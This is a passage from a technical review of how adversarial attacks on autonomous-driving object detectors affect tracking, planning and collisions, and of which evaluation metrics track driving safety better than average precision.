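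The 47% probably overstates the effect of the attack alone. The study gives no collision rate for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes, and YOLOv2 detected even unaltered signs from too short a distance for the vehicle to stop reliably at the two higher speeds. Without YOLOv2, the average for the original pattern falls to 33%. Wang and colleagues also added this pattern to recorded video digitally, so the test doesn't include the effects of printing and folds in the cloth. Even so, the 60% collision rate with YOLOv5 at 35 mph is hard to dismiss.

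### Small errors that pass through the tracker

Trackers filter out brief errors, but a small error that grows steadily can look like real movement. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, tested this with the camera-only 3D detectors BEVDet, BEVDepth and FastBEV++. They digitally covered a car in nuScenes recordings with a fixed pattern and passed the detectors' boxes to a tracker, a prediction program and a planner. As the viewing angle changed, the car's box drifted towards the ego vehicle's path, by an average of 0.12, 0.29 and 0.52 metres in three successive frames.

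The prediction program extended this drift into a lane change that the car wasn't making. On average, the predicted path came within about 1.5 metres of the ego vehicle's planned path, and the planner braked at 3 m/s² or more in 55% of cases. With a different tracker, prediction program and planner, this happened in 62% of cases.

Such an attack would barely lower nuScenes AP. If the box was accurate before the attack, a shift of 0.12 or 0.29 metres would leave it within all four of the benchmark's distance limits, and a shift of 0.52 metres would put it outside only the strictest, 0.5 metres. A much larger error that lasts one frame would lower AP more, but the tracker might filter it out.

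Hard braking depended on the pattern of the errors as well as their size. When Ju and colleagues dropped the requirement that the shift grow steadily, the final shift for BEVDet fell by a quarter, from 0.68 to 0.51 metres. Hard braking fell from 57.5% to 26.7% of cases with one set of driving software and from 65.0% to 41.7% with the other.

The rates come from conditions that favoured the attacker. Ju and colleagues chose 220 scenes in which the car was close to the ego vehicle's path and the viewing angle changed enough. They had white-box access to the detector, and a pattern computed for one detector moved the boxes of another by at most 0.13 metres. Their main results don't include how often the planners braked hard in the same scenes without the pattern. The recordings can't show what happened after the braking began. Nobody appears to have published a closed-loop test in which an attacked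 camera-only 3D detector feeds a separate tracker and planner.

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) tested the same type of error in a closed loop, but with LiDAR and collaborative perception, in which vehicles exchange sensor data to cover each other's blind spots. A malicious vehicle sent false data that shifted another vehicle's box by up to 0.5 metres per frame. On recorded data, the error grew to about 1.4 metres in tracking and then to an average of 3 to 5 metres in prediction.

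In the CARLA simulator, the ego vehicle braked on a clear road in 9 of 12 cases and on average lost 52% of its speed within a second. In ten other cases, a stopped vehicle partly blocked the lane and the attack moved its detected box out of the ego vehicle's path. The ego vehicle braked late in four of them, with less than 1.5 seconds left before a collision instead of 2.6. In two of the published examples, it hit the stopped vehicle, at 13.5 and 12.3 km/h.

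Several things stopped the attack in the other cases:

- A car that seemed to be cutting in was still far enough ahead that the planner did not treat it as a close vehicle in its lane, and the ego vehicle kept going at 23.2 km/h.
- The attack altered only every other frame, so a stopped car reappeared in the lane on an unaltered frame and the ego vehicle stopped safely.
- One ego vehicle had enough distance to brake comfortably despite the attack.
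- In a recorded scene, the tracker smoothed away almost the whole shift.

Planning margins can therefore stop an error that has got through detection, tracking and prediction. With so few cases, it's hard to say how often they do. The 95% confidence interval is about 43% to 95% for needless braking and about 12% to 74% for late braking. Zhang, Zhang and Mao also note that when they repeated the test on some roads where the attack had worked, the vehicle did not brake.

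### Can emergency braking or a driver prevent the crash?

Many vehicles have an automatic emergency brake that can overrule the normal driving software. How well it protects against an attack depends mainly on whether it has its own sensor. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with openpilot, which steers a car and controls its speed while a driver supervises. Openpilot's network uses camera images to estimate the distance to the car ahead and the path of the lane, but it doesn't produce 3D boxes for all surrounding road users.

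The researchers injected errors into the network's outputs in a closed-loop simulator instead of showing it patches. They used error sizes reported by earlier patch studies. One error added 10 metres to the estimated distance to the car ahead, rising to 38 metres at close range. Another bent the vehicle's intended path, and a third type of test combined the two. The results therefore show how well the protections work once an attack has succeeded, not how often a patch would succeed.

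Each type of error had 120 runs, in six highway scenarios with the ego vehicle starting at 50 mph. Without an attack, 12 of 120 runs ended in an accident, ten of them when the car ahead suddenly braked to a stop. With an attack and no protection, every run did. The protections prevented these shares of the accidents:

| Protection | Distance error | Steering error | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
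| Emergency brake with its own sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Emergency brake using the false data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Driver alone | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Driver and software limits | 45% | 46% | 38% |
| Driver, limits and brake using the false data | 51% | 47% | 50% |
| Driver, limits and brake with its own sensor | 100% | 53% | 52% |

The software limits reject commands to accelerate or brake beyond set values. The 40% figure for a driver alone is uncertain because the accident shares in the same row of the published table add up to 52%, which would mean the driver prevented 48%.

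An emergency brake with its own sensor prevented every accident that the distance error would have caused, but one that relied on the same false distance as openpilot prevented fewer than one in five. A radar that controls the brake directly may therefore matter more against camera attacks than a better tracker. The brake was much less effective against steering errors, since stopping the car doesn't put it back in its lane.

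The perfect score also depends on how early the simulated vehicle brakes. It applies 90% of its braking force when the time to collision, in seconds, falls below its speed in metres per second divided by 3.8. At 50 mph that threshold is 5.9 seconds, so a car ahead doing 30 mph is still about 53 metres away when this braking starts. Braking later to avoid false alarms would leave less room to stop. Chen, Xiao and colleagues counted accidents but didn't measure how often braking this early was unnecessary.

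Drivers helped less than one might hope. The simulated driver took 2.5 seconds to react, and at 50 mph a car travels 56 metres in that time. Faster reactions helped most with steering errors:

| Accidents prevented by the driver alone | 1.0 s | 1.5 s | 2.0 s | 2.5 s | 3.0 s | 3.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance error | 53% | 55% | 55% | 40% | 43% | 42% |
| Steering error | 78% | 56% | 58% | 48% | 53% | 40% |
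| Both errors | 71% | 70% | 68% | 69% | 61% | 53% |

A simulated driver who reacted within a second still failed to prevent almost half of the accidents caused by distance errors. But this driver brakes only after a warning or another set trigger, such as coming within a car's length of the vehicle ahead. A real driver might notice sooner that the car isn't slowing down, or might not be looking at the road at all.

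The protections can interfere with one another. When both errors were present, a driver alone prevented 69% of accidents. Adding the software limits lowered this to 38%, and adding the emergency brake as well raised it to 50% or 52%. Chen, Xiao and colleagues blame the emergency brake, which has priority over the driver, but the limits, or the way they interact with the driver's commands, seem the more probable cause. However, the researchers did not test the driver and the emergency brake without the limits.

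All of these protections are for vehicles that brake too little or steer wrongly. An emergency brake can't stop a vehicle from braking for a ghost, because it can add braking but not cancel it. If it uses the attacked camera, it might also brake for the ghost. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that controllers and GPS-based rules sometimes overruled false commands from networks that plan directly, but attacks meant to stop the vehicle often still worked.

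### Tests on physical vehicles

Closed-loop tests with physical vehicles are rare, and none of those described here measured crashes. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) used small research vehicles that follow a track at 1 to 2 metres per second. The vehicles have no 3D detector, because a network computes the steering from a single camera image. The main measure of driving was how far the steering differed from normal.

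Projecting false lane lines onto the track changed the steering by 0.27 on the vehicle's control scale. Projected gradient descent, which alters every pixel, changed it by 0.42. But the vehicle's computer had to calculate that second attack while driving, which increased the processing time by 3,360% and cut the frame rate by 68.5%. The delay may have caused some of the steering error.

The altered images also differed from those in the detection studies. The attack could change a pixel by up to about 57 units on a scale of 255, compared with 5 in the tests by Xie and colleagues. It started from random noise within that limit, and its ten steps together could move each value by only a tenth of the limit. Most of the change was therefore noise, so the result shows little about how a carefully computed perturbation would affect the steering. The low speed also matters, since a vehicle braking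 at 6 m/s² from 2 metres per second stops in about 33 centimetres, and a late detection therefore has almost no consequence.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, drove four production car models from major brands past STOP signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs carrying patterns from three published hiding attacks. They had no access to the cars' software, so they computed the patterns on two publicly available 2D detectors and relied on the patterns working on other systems too.

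The attacks failed in all three runs for 28 of the 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign type. They succeeded in all three runs for the other two, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for patterns transferred to other detectors. Both successes were against the STOP-sign function of the same car. One used a method with a reported transfer rate of only 18.9%, so a low average in academic tests doesn't guarantee that a particular car is safe.

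This may be partly because the cars keep detected signs in memory. Wang, Xie and colleagues showed each car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four models still responded as if the sign were there. A tracker typically drops a hidden object within about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position.

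Memory of this kind makes hiding a sign much harder than faking one. Suppose a car has five separate chances to detect a sign, and the attack has a 50% chance of succeeding each time. To hide the sign, the attack must succeed all five times, and the chance of that is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. To make the car display a false sign, it needs to succeed only once, and the chance of that is about 97%. When the researchers rescored earlier attacks to account for memory, some reported success rates of 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access.

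Memory can't fully explain why attacks failed in the road tests, though. The only car that doesn't remember signs resisted all six attacks on its STOP-sign function, while the car that two attacks fooled does remember them. The patterns may have failed mainly because the cars' networks differ too much from the public detectors. An attacker who obtained a car's actual network might do much better.

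The tests took place at 5 mph in sunlight on the roof of a car park, and the researchers recorded what each car displayed, not whether it braked. A car can remember a STOP sign for a minute because the sign stays where it is. If it remembered the positions of pedestrians and other cars for that long, it would register them in places they had already left, so these cars' resistance to hidden signs is weak evidence of how they would respond to hidden road users.

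## Does precision predict safe driving when nobody attacks?

Among unattacked detectors, average precision (AP) is a good guide to how often the vehicle crashes. In the main closed-loop study of this question (Schreier et al., 2023), AP had a correlation of 0.90 with the number of collisions. This is compatible with the divergence between AP and safety that Zhang et al. (2021) found under attack. Ordinary detectors probably differ mainly in how many errors they make, whereas an attack also changes which errors they make.

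### Sixteen detectors and one planner

Schreier and colleagues trained eight LiDAR detector designs and saved each one after 36 and after 72 hours of training, which gave them 16 detectors of varying quality. They tested each detector in the same driving software on CARLA's Longest6 routes, 36 routes of about 1.5 km through dense traffic in six towns. A tracker passed on only objects it had followed for four frames in a row, and a learned planner called PlanT chose the path. The simulator supplied the lane and the traffic light states, so only the detector changed between tests.

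They then computed detection scores on recordings of the same drives and calculated the Pearson correlation between those scores and the driving results. This correlation is 1 or −1 if the plotted points lie exactly on a sloped straight line, and 0 if the two quantities have no linear relationship. The table gives absolute values.

| Measure | Correlation with collisions | Correlation with Driving Score |
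|---|---|---|
| AP, near objects weighted more | 0.955 | below 0.805 |
| nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) | 0.907 | 0.852 |
| AP | 0.903 | 0.805 |
| AP, weighted by accuracy of heading | 0.894 | 0.742 |
| Average displacement of the planned path | 0.770 | 0.784 |
| Displacement of the path's last point | 0.653 | 0.703 |

AP accounts for about 82% of the variation in collisions across detectors (the squared correlation). Giving closer objects more weight raises this to 91%, probably because many collisions happen when the detector misses something directly ahead. The weighted version predicts the Driving Score less well, because it gives higher scores to detectors that make the vehicle drive defensively, while the Driving Score also depends on completing the route.

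For the two displacement measures, Schreier and colleagues ran PlanT on the true objects and again on the detected ones, and measured how far apart the two planned paths were. These measures did worst, even though they use the vehicle's own planner, possibly because a needless slowdown can move the planned path as far as a failure to brake does.

### Limits of the Tübingen study

With 16 detectors, the 95% confidence interval for AP's correlation with collisions is about 0.74 to 0.97. Two versions of the same design are not fully independent, and if the study effectively had only eight data points, the interval would widen to 0.55 to 0.98. AP correlates with collisions in either case, but the ranking of the measures is much less certain. Liao and colleagues report a weaker correlation of 0.699 between mAP and collision rate in another simulation.

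AP could correlate less closely with collisions for camera-based detectors than for LiDAR ones, because depth errors lower camera-based detectors' AP so much. The study also counted total collisions on the routes rather than collisions per kilometre, so a vehicle that got stuck early had fewer chances to crash. A detector that often stopped the vehicle by reporting objects that weren't there might therefore look safe.

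The choice of planner matters too. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) reports that the original PlanT ignores pedestrians, disobeys stop signs and drives unnaturally slowly. Failing to detect a pedestrian therefore can't change its path, and its low speed gives it more time to recover from a late detection. PlanT also considered only objects within 30 metres, which may help explain why giving more weight to near objects improved the correlation.

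Schreier and colleagues used only one planner, which they acknowledge is an important limitation. Another planner could respond differently to the same detection error. When Gerstenecker and colleagues moved a construction site from the ego vehicle's lane to the opposite one, their newer planner still swerved as if its own lane were blocked. When they removed the cones but left the warning sign in the lane, the planner did not react.

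### A test with cameras and two planners

Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) fill some of these gaps in *Beyond the Benchmark*. They ran three camera-based detectors on a vehicle whose cameras differed from those used in training, for example in height and field of view. They also corrected for these differences without retraining the detectors, which gave them six versions to compare. Each version supplied its detections to a rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, and a learned one, Diffusion Planner, on 16-second drives.

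| Source of the objects | mAP for vehicles | Collisions, PDM-Closed | Collisions, Diffusion Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| True objects | – | 6.9% | 29.5% |
| StreamPETR, as released | 2.9% | 25.8% | 38.3% |
| StreamPETR, corrected | 45.0% | 15.2% | 25.8% |
| Sparse4D v3, as released | 34.6% | 17.0% | 31.0% |
| Sparse4D v3, corrected | 44.6% | 15.2% | 27.3% |
| Autoware's StreamPETR, as released | 20.4% | 19.9% | 26.9% |
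| Autoware's StreamPETR, corrected | 40.5% | 12.7% | 27.2% |

The correlation between mAP and collisions, calculated from this table, is −0.95 for PDM-Closed and −0.81 for Diffusion Planner. Without the worst detector, it is −0.84 for PDM-Closed but only −0.18 for Diffusion Planner, so one poor detector accounts for nearly all of the relationship for this learned planner. Diffusion Planner collided more often when it had the true objects than with four of the six detectors. This suggests that most of its collisions came from its own faults, which better detection can't fix.

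Even with PDM-Closed, mAP is better at separating bad detectors from good ones than at ranking the good ones. The detector with the fewest collisions had an mAP of 40.5%, while two others had about 45%.

StreamPETR as released had an mAP near zero, yet PDM-Closed, using its detections, completed 71.4% of drives without colliding, committing a traffic violation, leaving the road or stalling. With the true objects, PDM-Closed completed 89.7%. Collisions were nearly four times as common with StreamPETR's detections as with the true objects. The pattern resembles DSGN's under the 2021 perturbation attack.

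These drives were only partly closed-loop. The planner started each new plan from the vehicle's current position, but other road users followed their recorded paths. Zhu and colleagues also report a single mAP per detector for both planners, which suggests that the boxes came from recorded images and did not change with the vehicle's path.

### How an attack changes the mix of errors

The number of dangerous errors a detector makes is its total errors multiplied by the share that are dangerous. Training improves a detector on both near and far objects, so a better detector tends to make fewer errors of every kind. If the dangerous share is about the same for all detectors, the total is a good indicator of how many dangerous errors each one makes. The share is probably not exactly constant, because if it were, giving more weight to near objects would not have changed the correlation in the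 Tübingen study.

An attack can drastically change the share of errors that are dangerous. In the following invented example, an error is dangerous if it affects the ego vehicle's path. Average precision (AP) usually falls as errors increase, though it is not simply a count of them.

| Invented case | Errors in 100 scenes | Dangerous errors | Dangerous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 100 | 5 | 5% |
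| Detector B | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| Detector C | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| Detector A under a perturbation attack | 400 | 6 | 1.5% |
| Detector A under a patch attack | 130 | 35 | 27% |

Among the three unattacked detectors, the total number of errors perfectly predicts the number of dangerous ones. The perturbation attack adds 300 errors to detector A's usual 100, but only one of them is in the vehicle's path. Detector A then makes as many errors as detector C but less than a third as many dangerous ones. The patch attack adds only 30 errors, but all of them are ghost objects in the lane. Detector A then makes fewer errors than detector B but more than three times as many dangerous ones. When the two attacked cases are included, the correlation between total and dangerous errors drops from 1 to −0.17.

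A high correlation among ordinary detectors is therefore weak evidence about detectors under attack. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with scores for planners. The study compared pairs of planned paths that were alike in everything the score measured, except that one path in each pair ran against the direction of traffic for an average of 8.8 metres. The two paths received practically the same score. Training two versions of the ReCogDrive planner to raise the score did raise it, but the planner kept to the correct direction slightly less often. A score that works on ordinary outputs can thus stop working once someone optimises the outputs. The parallel is only partial, because those developers wanted a higher score, while an attacker wants detection errors and may not care about AP.

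### Could open-loop testing explain the divergence?

The 2021 experiment and the Tübingen study may have reached different results because of the type of test rather than the attack. The 2021 experiment was open-loop and found a divergence, while the Tübingen study was closed-loop and found close agreement. The two studies also used different sensors and planners, so comparing them can't show whether the type of test was responsible.

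This explanation is plausible for both kinds of attack. On a 1.5 km route, the vehicle meets many more cars than in the 15 metres of a 2021 plan, so a detector with almost no AP would have more opportunities to cause a crash. A ghost may disappear as the vehicle gets closer, and the planner can then find a path again. Closed-loop testing could therefore make the perturbation attack look worse and the patch attack look milder, which would bring both results closer to what we would expect from their AP.

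Research on planners shows how misleading open-loop results can be:

- Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, compared 83 planners. The distance between the planned and the recorded path had almost no correlation with closed-loop scores. Simulating the plan and scoring the result, including any collisions, gave a correlation of 0.83. Adding tests from positions that the vehicle might have drifted to raised it to 0.89.
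- Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, tested 82 versions of a driving network on the Longest6 routes. Their best open-loop measure, which gives more weight to errors where the network is uncertain, reached a correlation of 0.69 with the Driving Score. Two older measures reached 0.22 and 0.56.
- Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for eight driving systems. A combined open-loop score ranked them almost as closed-loop driving did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but its collision component alone reached only 0.45. All eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on that component, so it had little power to separate them.
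- Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *iPad*, compared 20 saved versions of their driving network. Those with better open-loop collision scores tended to drive worse in closed loop, perhaps because the recorded traffic in the open-loop test couldn't react to the vehicle.

In *Beyond the Benchmark*, training raised a planner's open-loop score from 0.698 to 0.809 but also raised its closed-loop collision rate from 4.4% to 12.2%. The trained planner began each plan about 0.7 metres per second too fast. This error hardly mattered in a single plan, but in closed loop the vehicle repeated it with every new plan.

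The 2021 experiment checked planned paths for collisions, so it resembles the better open-loop measures more than the ones based on distance from a recorded path. All of these studies compare planners or complete driving networks, not detectors. They show only that open-loop testing could have distorted the 2021 results.

Component scores and driving performance also diverged in two closed-loop experiments, which suggests that open-loop testing isn't the full explanation. Tanaka and colleagues found clearly different driving scores at almost the same mAP. In the STOP-sign tests, the attack with the higher success rate against the detector was the one that caused no violations. Neither experiment attacked a 3D detector. The change in the mix of errors is still more likely to be the main cause, although open-loop testing may have exaggerated its effect.

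### An experiment to separate the two explanations

A direct test would lower the AP of the same camera-based detectors to the same levels in three ways: stopping their training early, applying a perturbation attack, and applying a patch attack. The test would then run each version through the same scenarios in open loop and in closed loop, with the same tracker and at least two planners.

If the mix of errors is the cause, detectors with equal AP will have different collision rates in closed loop, depending on how their AP was lowered. If open-loop testing is the cause, the differences will appear only in open-loop results, and detectors with equal AP will have roughly equal collision rates in closed loop. If the differences shrink in closed loop but don't disappear, both explanations are partly right.

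The main difficulty is that collisions are rare. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026), a closed-loop comparison of how different perception set-ups affect braking, recorded between two and eight preventable collisions per set-up in 465 runs. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between collision rates of 1% and 2%, a study needs about 2,300 runs per condition. If harder scenarios raised the rates to 10% and 20%, about 200 runs per condition would be enough.

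The simulator could pause while the software computes the perturbation for each frame, so the attack wouldn't slow the vehicle's reactions. The other traffic would have to react to the ego vehicle, because a car replaying a recorded path would hit an ego vehicle that had stopped for an object that wasn't there. Logging the position and duration of every error would also test the mix explanation directly. If that explanation is right, the number of lasting errors in the vehicle's path should predict collisions about equally well with and without an attack, even where AP does not.

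## Which measures follow safety more closely than precision?

Measures that account for a detection error's location, direction and duration tend to follow driving results more closely than average precision (AP). In one set of simulations, a measure called NDS-USC had a correlation of 0.925 with the collision rate, compared with 0.699 for mAP. But researchers designed most of these measures with missed or misplaced objects in mind. Several give a ghost in the ego vehicle's lane the same score as a ghost beside the road, although the difference in position probably explains much of what happened in the 2021 experiment. Nobody appears to have validated any of these measures on attacked detectors.

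### Change in the planned path

Planning KL-divergence (PKL) measures how much a detector's errors change what a planner is likely to do. Philion and colleagues trained their path-predicting network on about 1.2 million vehicle paths from nuScenes. From a map and the boxes of the past two seconds, it outputs a probability for each 30-centimetre square in which the vehicle might be at each moment over roughly the next four seconds. They run the network once with the true boxes and once with the detector's boxes, and compare the two results:

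PKL = Σₜ Σₓ Pₜ(x) · ln( Pₜ(x) / Qₜ(x) )

Pₜ(x) is the probability of square x at time t with the true boxes, and Qₜ(x) is the same probability with the detector's boxes. A perfect detector scores 0, and higher scores are worse.

Suppose there are only two outcomes, driving on and stopping. On a clear road, the true boxes give them probabilities of 90% and 10%. A ghost in the lane reverses these, so PKL is 0.9 × ln 9 − 0.1 × ln 9, or 1.76. A roadside ghost that shifts them only to 88% and 12% gives a PKL of 0.002. However, PKL doesn't show whether the change is dangerous. If the detector misses a real car blocking the lane, the probability of driving on is 90% instead of the 10% given by the true boxes. PKL is again 1.76, so driving into a stationary car gets the same score as stopping needlessly.

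Philion and colleagues also took 75 cases where PKL and NDS disagreed about which of two sets of errors in the same scene was worse, and asked people which set was more dangerous. The answer matched PKL's ranking in 79% of 730 responses. Some comments suggest that not everyone understood the task, so this is only modest support for PKL.

*The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (Guo, Caesar and colleagues, 2020) computed PKL for every entry in the nuScenes detection challenge. The rank correlation between PKL and mAP was 0.93 across all entries but 0.47 among those with an mAP above 45%, so the choice of measure matters most when detectors are already good. The paper also tested rings of ghost cars placed around the ego vehicle. Five ghosts gave a PKL of 15.9 at 20 metres and 199.0 at 3 metres, whereas the three detectors it studied most closely scored between 0.65 and 1.79.

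PKL depends on the scene as well as the detector. At night, mAP for the LiDAR detector MEGVII fell from 53% to 37%, but its PKL improved from 0.77 to 0.30, perhaps because there were fewer road users to plan around. PKL also depends on the confidence cut-off. For MonoDIS, it was 1.78 with a cut-off of 0.3 for cars and 4.23 with no cut-off.

The most serious objection is that different planning algorithms or training methods could give inconsistent results, as Deng, Qi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective*. In the Tübingen study by Schreier and colleagues, two related measures of change in the planned path followed collisions less closely than AP did, which gives some reason for this worry. PKL's network also has no route to follow, so it may be unable to determine whether to turn left or right at a junction, as Guo and colleagues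 note.

One remedy is to use the vehicle's own planner to judge which detection errors matter. *Check Your Blind Spots* places a hypothetical object at each point of a grid and records where the object would change the planner's action. For a simple braking controller, these points form a corridor ahead of the vehicle. The corridor shrinks if the vehicle is already slowing down and disappears if it is braking hard, because no stronger action is available. The study uses this area to decide which parts of an image to process at high resolution. The same calculation could show which ghosts and missed objects matter, but only for that planner at that moment.

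### Where the near side of the object is

A geometric measure avoids the planner altogether. Deng and colleagues proposed the support distance error (SDE), which uses two distances. The lateral distance runs from the object's outline to a line along the ego vehicle's heading. The longitudinal distance runs from the outline to a line at right angles to that heading, through the vehicle's centre. In each direction,

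error = true distance − predicted distance

and SDE is the larger of the two errors, ignoring the sign. A positive error means that the predicted outline sticks out towards the vehicle, and a negative one means that part of the real object is uncovered. If the box for a car straight ahead is 0.8 metres too far away, the longitudinal error is −0.8 metres. If it is 0.8 metres too near, the error is +0.8 metres. Both give an SDE of 0.8 metres, so a safety test should report the signed errors too.

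Deng and colleagues compared SDE with IoU on Waymo recordings, using a LiDAR detector. They enlarged the ego vehicle's outline by 80% and looked for objects that overlapped it. When the predicted box and the real object both overlapped the outline, the average IoU was 0.903 and the average SDE was 0.114 metres. When only one of them did, meaning the detector was wrong about the overlap, the average IoU was almost the same at 0.904, but the average SDE was higher at 0.162 metres. The recorded vehicle never hit anything, so these overlaps are not crashes.

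Liao and colleagues tested a similar idea against simulated collisions. Their measure, Uncompromising Spatial Constraints (USC), gives a box full marks if it covers the whole object in the camera's view and its near side is no farther away than the object's. Otherwise the score is

USC = IoGT × ADR

IoGT (intersection over ground truth) is the share of the object's area in the camera view that the predicted box covers. ADR (average distance ratio) uses three points on the near side: the closest point and the two outermost visible corners. For each point, it divides the true distance by the predicted distance and caps the result at 1, then takes the geometric mean of the three values. The formula printed in the 2026 article makes 1 the lowest possible value instead of the highest, but that contradicts the article's own description and would give a perfect score to boxes that are too far away.

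Suppose a tall truck is 20 metres ahead and the detector predicts a box of the right size but 1 metre too far away. In the camera view, the box's front is 20/21 of the right width and height, so IoGT is about 0.91. ADR is about 0.95 and USC is 0.86. If the box is 1 metre too near, it covers the truck completely and USC is 1.

mAUSC is USC averaged over matched boxes and then over object classes. NDS-USC is the average of mAUSC and NDS. The table shows the absolute correlation of each measure with the collision rate in closed-loop simulation.

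| Measure | Correlation with collision rate | Variation explained (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| mAP | 0.699 | 49% |
| NDS | 0.806 | 65% |
| mAUSC | 0.814 | 66% |
| NDS-USC | 0.925 | 86% |

On its own, mAUSC followed safety barely more closely than NDS. Combining the two helped more, probably because USC covers only boxes that match a real object, while NDS also falls when the detector misses objects or reports ones that aren't there. The figures come from the group that designed the measure, and Liao and colleagues give no margins of error. AP with extra weight for near objects did slightly better in the Tübingen study, but the simulations differ too much to show which measure is better.

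NDS-USC keeps the ordinary detection score because USC alone misses some detection errors. In *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that a detector could satisfy the safety conditions by placing every box just in front of the vehicle, but the vehicle would then never move. They add that a box can meet the safety conditions in two successive frames and still cause the tracker to get the object's speed wrong. USC is calculated one frame at a time, so it can't capture that error.

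### How hard the vehicle would have to brake

Kaul and colleagues express errors in physical units. For a ghost, they calculate the constant braking that would bring the ego vehicle down to the ghost's apparent speed just before reaching it:

a = (v − u)² / ( 2 × (R − (v − u) × t) )

Here v is the ego vehicle's speed, u is the ghost's speed, R is the distance between them and t is the vehicle's reaction time, set at 0.3 seconds. False Speed Reduction (FSR) is the average of a over the ghost's lifetime, multiplied by the length of that lifetime. Maximum Deceleration Rate (MDR) applies to missed objects and is the hardest braking the object would have required at any moment while it went undetected. The required braking also depends on the object's own acceleration, but for a stationary object it reduces to v² / (2 × (R − v × t)).

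They class a ghost as critical if its FSR is at least 2.5 m/s, and a missed object as critical if its MDR is at least 4 m/s². Most errors fell below these thresholds and would have required little braking. They report a range of 65% to 93% in their summary, but the counts in their results give 68% for trucks that BEVFusion missed on nuScenes and more than 99% for some ghost cars on Argoverse 2, another set of driving recordings.

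Counting how long ghost cars last can reverse a ranking of systems. On nuScenes, the detector CenterPoint produced more ghost cars than a system using the tracker AB3DMOT (40,172 against 36,239), but the AB3DMOT ghosts lasted longer or required harder braking. Their total FSR was 60,242 metres per second, compared with 39,955 for CenterPoint. Counting duration is useful for judging attacks because a brief ghost may never get past the tracker.

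FSR can exceed the speed a vehicle would actually lose, though. The recorded vehicle drove on as if the ghost weren't there, so the calculation counts the same braking again in every frame. A vehicle that had braked would already have been going more slowly. The largest value for a single ghost was 200 metres per second, or 720 km/h.

A vehicle can also avoid a collision by steering, so Kaul and colleagues calculate the sideways acceleration needed to steer clear of the object. In one recording, BEVFusion missed a car in the ego vehicle's lane for 38 frames. MDR reached its upper limit of 10 m/s², but steering around the car would have required only about 0.5 m/s². The calculation leaves out lanes and other traffic, so it doesn't show whether there was room to steer.

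### Which objects the vehicle could hit

A missed cyclist in front of the vehicle matters more than a missed parked car on the other side of the street. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, describe a measure, first presented in 2020, that uses responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) to identify missed objects that are critical to safety. RSS is a set of formulas for the distances a vehicle should keep from others. The researchers predict all movements over a period slightly longer than the ego vehicle needs to stop. They class a missed object as safety-critical if it would come closer than the RSS distance during that period.

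They then estimate how severe a collision would be. They multiply the detection score, which combines the number of errors with the accuracy of the boxes, by a factor that depends on the worst missed object in each frame. The factor is 0.9 for a collision with almost no effect, 0.75 for a risk of minor injuries, 0.5 for serious injuries and 0 for a probable death. In one test, the researchers raised the speeds in a KITTI scene with nine road users to put a cyclist on a collision course. The detector found five of the nine and reported no false detections, so its precision was 100% and its recall 56%, but its safety score was 0 because it had missed the cyclist.

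The safety score can also rank detectors differently from mAP. On KITTI, the 2D detector Faster R-CNN had a higher mAP than YOLOv3 (0.64 against 0.51) but a slightly lower safety score (0.46 against 0.48). Volk and colleagues did not test whether either score predicted collisions.

Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, simplified this approach and added lane detection, because a missed car in the next lane matters more if the vehicle has also misjudged where its own lane runs. Each object gets a criticality c between 0 and 1, partly from the time to collision (TTC) in seconds:

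c = 1 / (1 + e^(3 × (TTC − 2.5)))

A collision one second away gives 0.99, and one four seconds away gives 0.01. Statistical models of real accidents supply a severity for the possible collision, also from 0 to 1. The weight w of a missed object is its criticality multiplied by its severity, and the safety score for object detection is

S = 1 − (16w₀ + 4w₁ + w₂ + …) / (16c₀ + 4c₁ + c₂ + …)

The score weights the worst object sixteen times as heavily as most others, so one dangerous miss lowers it substantially even when many other detections are correct. In a simulated junction, a detector missed a car approaching from the left that was about to hit the ego vehicle. The score fell from 0.74 to 0.04 as the car came closer, while F1, which combines precision and recall, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93.

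A weakness of the formulas is that they give any predicted collision a criticality of almost 1, however far in the future it is. This happens because the final criticality is the highest of several values, and one of them depends on how close the two vehicles will come, which is zero in any collision. Gamerdinger and colleagues tested EPSM with artificial detection errors on 159 simulated scenarios that all contained a collision. No planner responded to those errors, so the results show that EPSM differs from F1, but not that it predicts crashes better.

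Tanaka and colleagues changed AP itself. Their planning-aware version, P-mAP, leaves out objects hidden behind others and compares the corners of the boxes instead of their centres. It also rejects a box whose near side is more than 0.5 metres farther away than the real one. They tested it on the same altered boxes that they had given to a planner in a closed loop:

| Change to the true boxes | mAP | P-mAP | Driving score |
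|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.928 |
| Objects within 20 m, 0.6 m nearer | 83.2 | 76.6 | 0.935 |
| Objects within 20 m, 0.6 m farther away | 83.3 | 24.7 | 0.858 |
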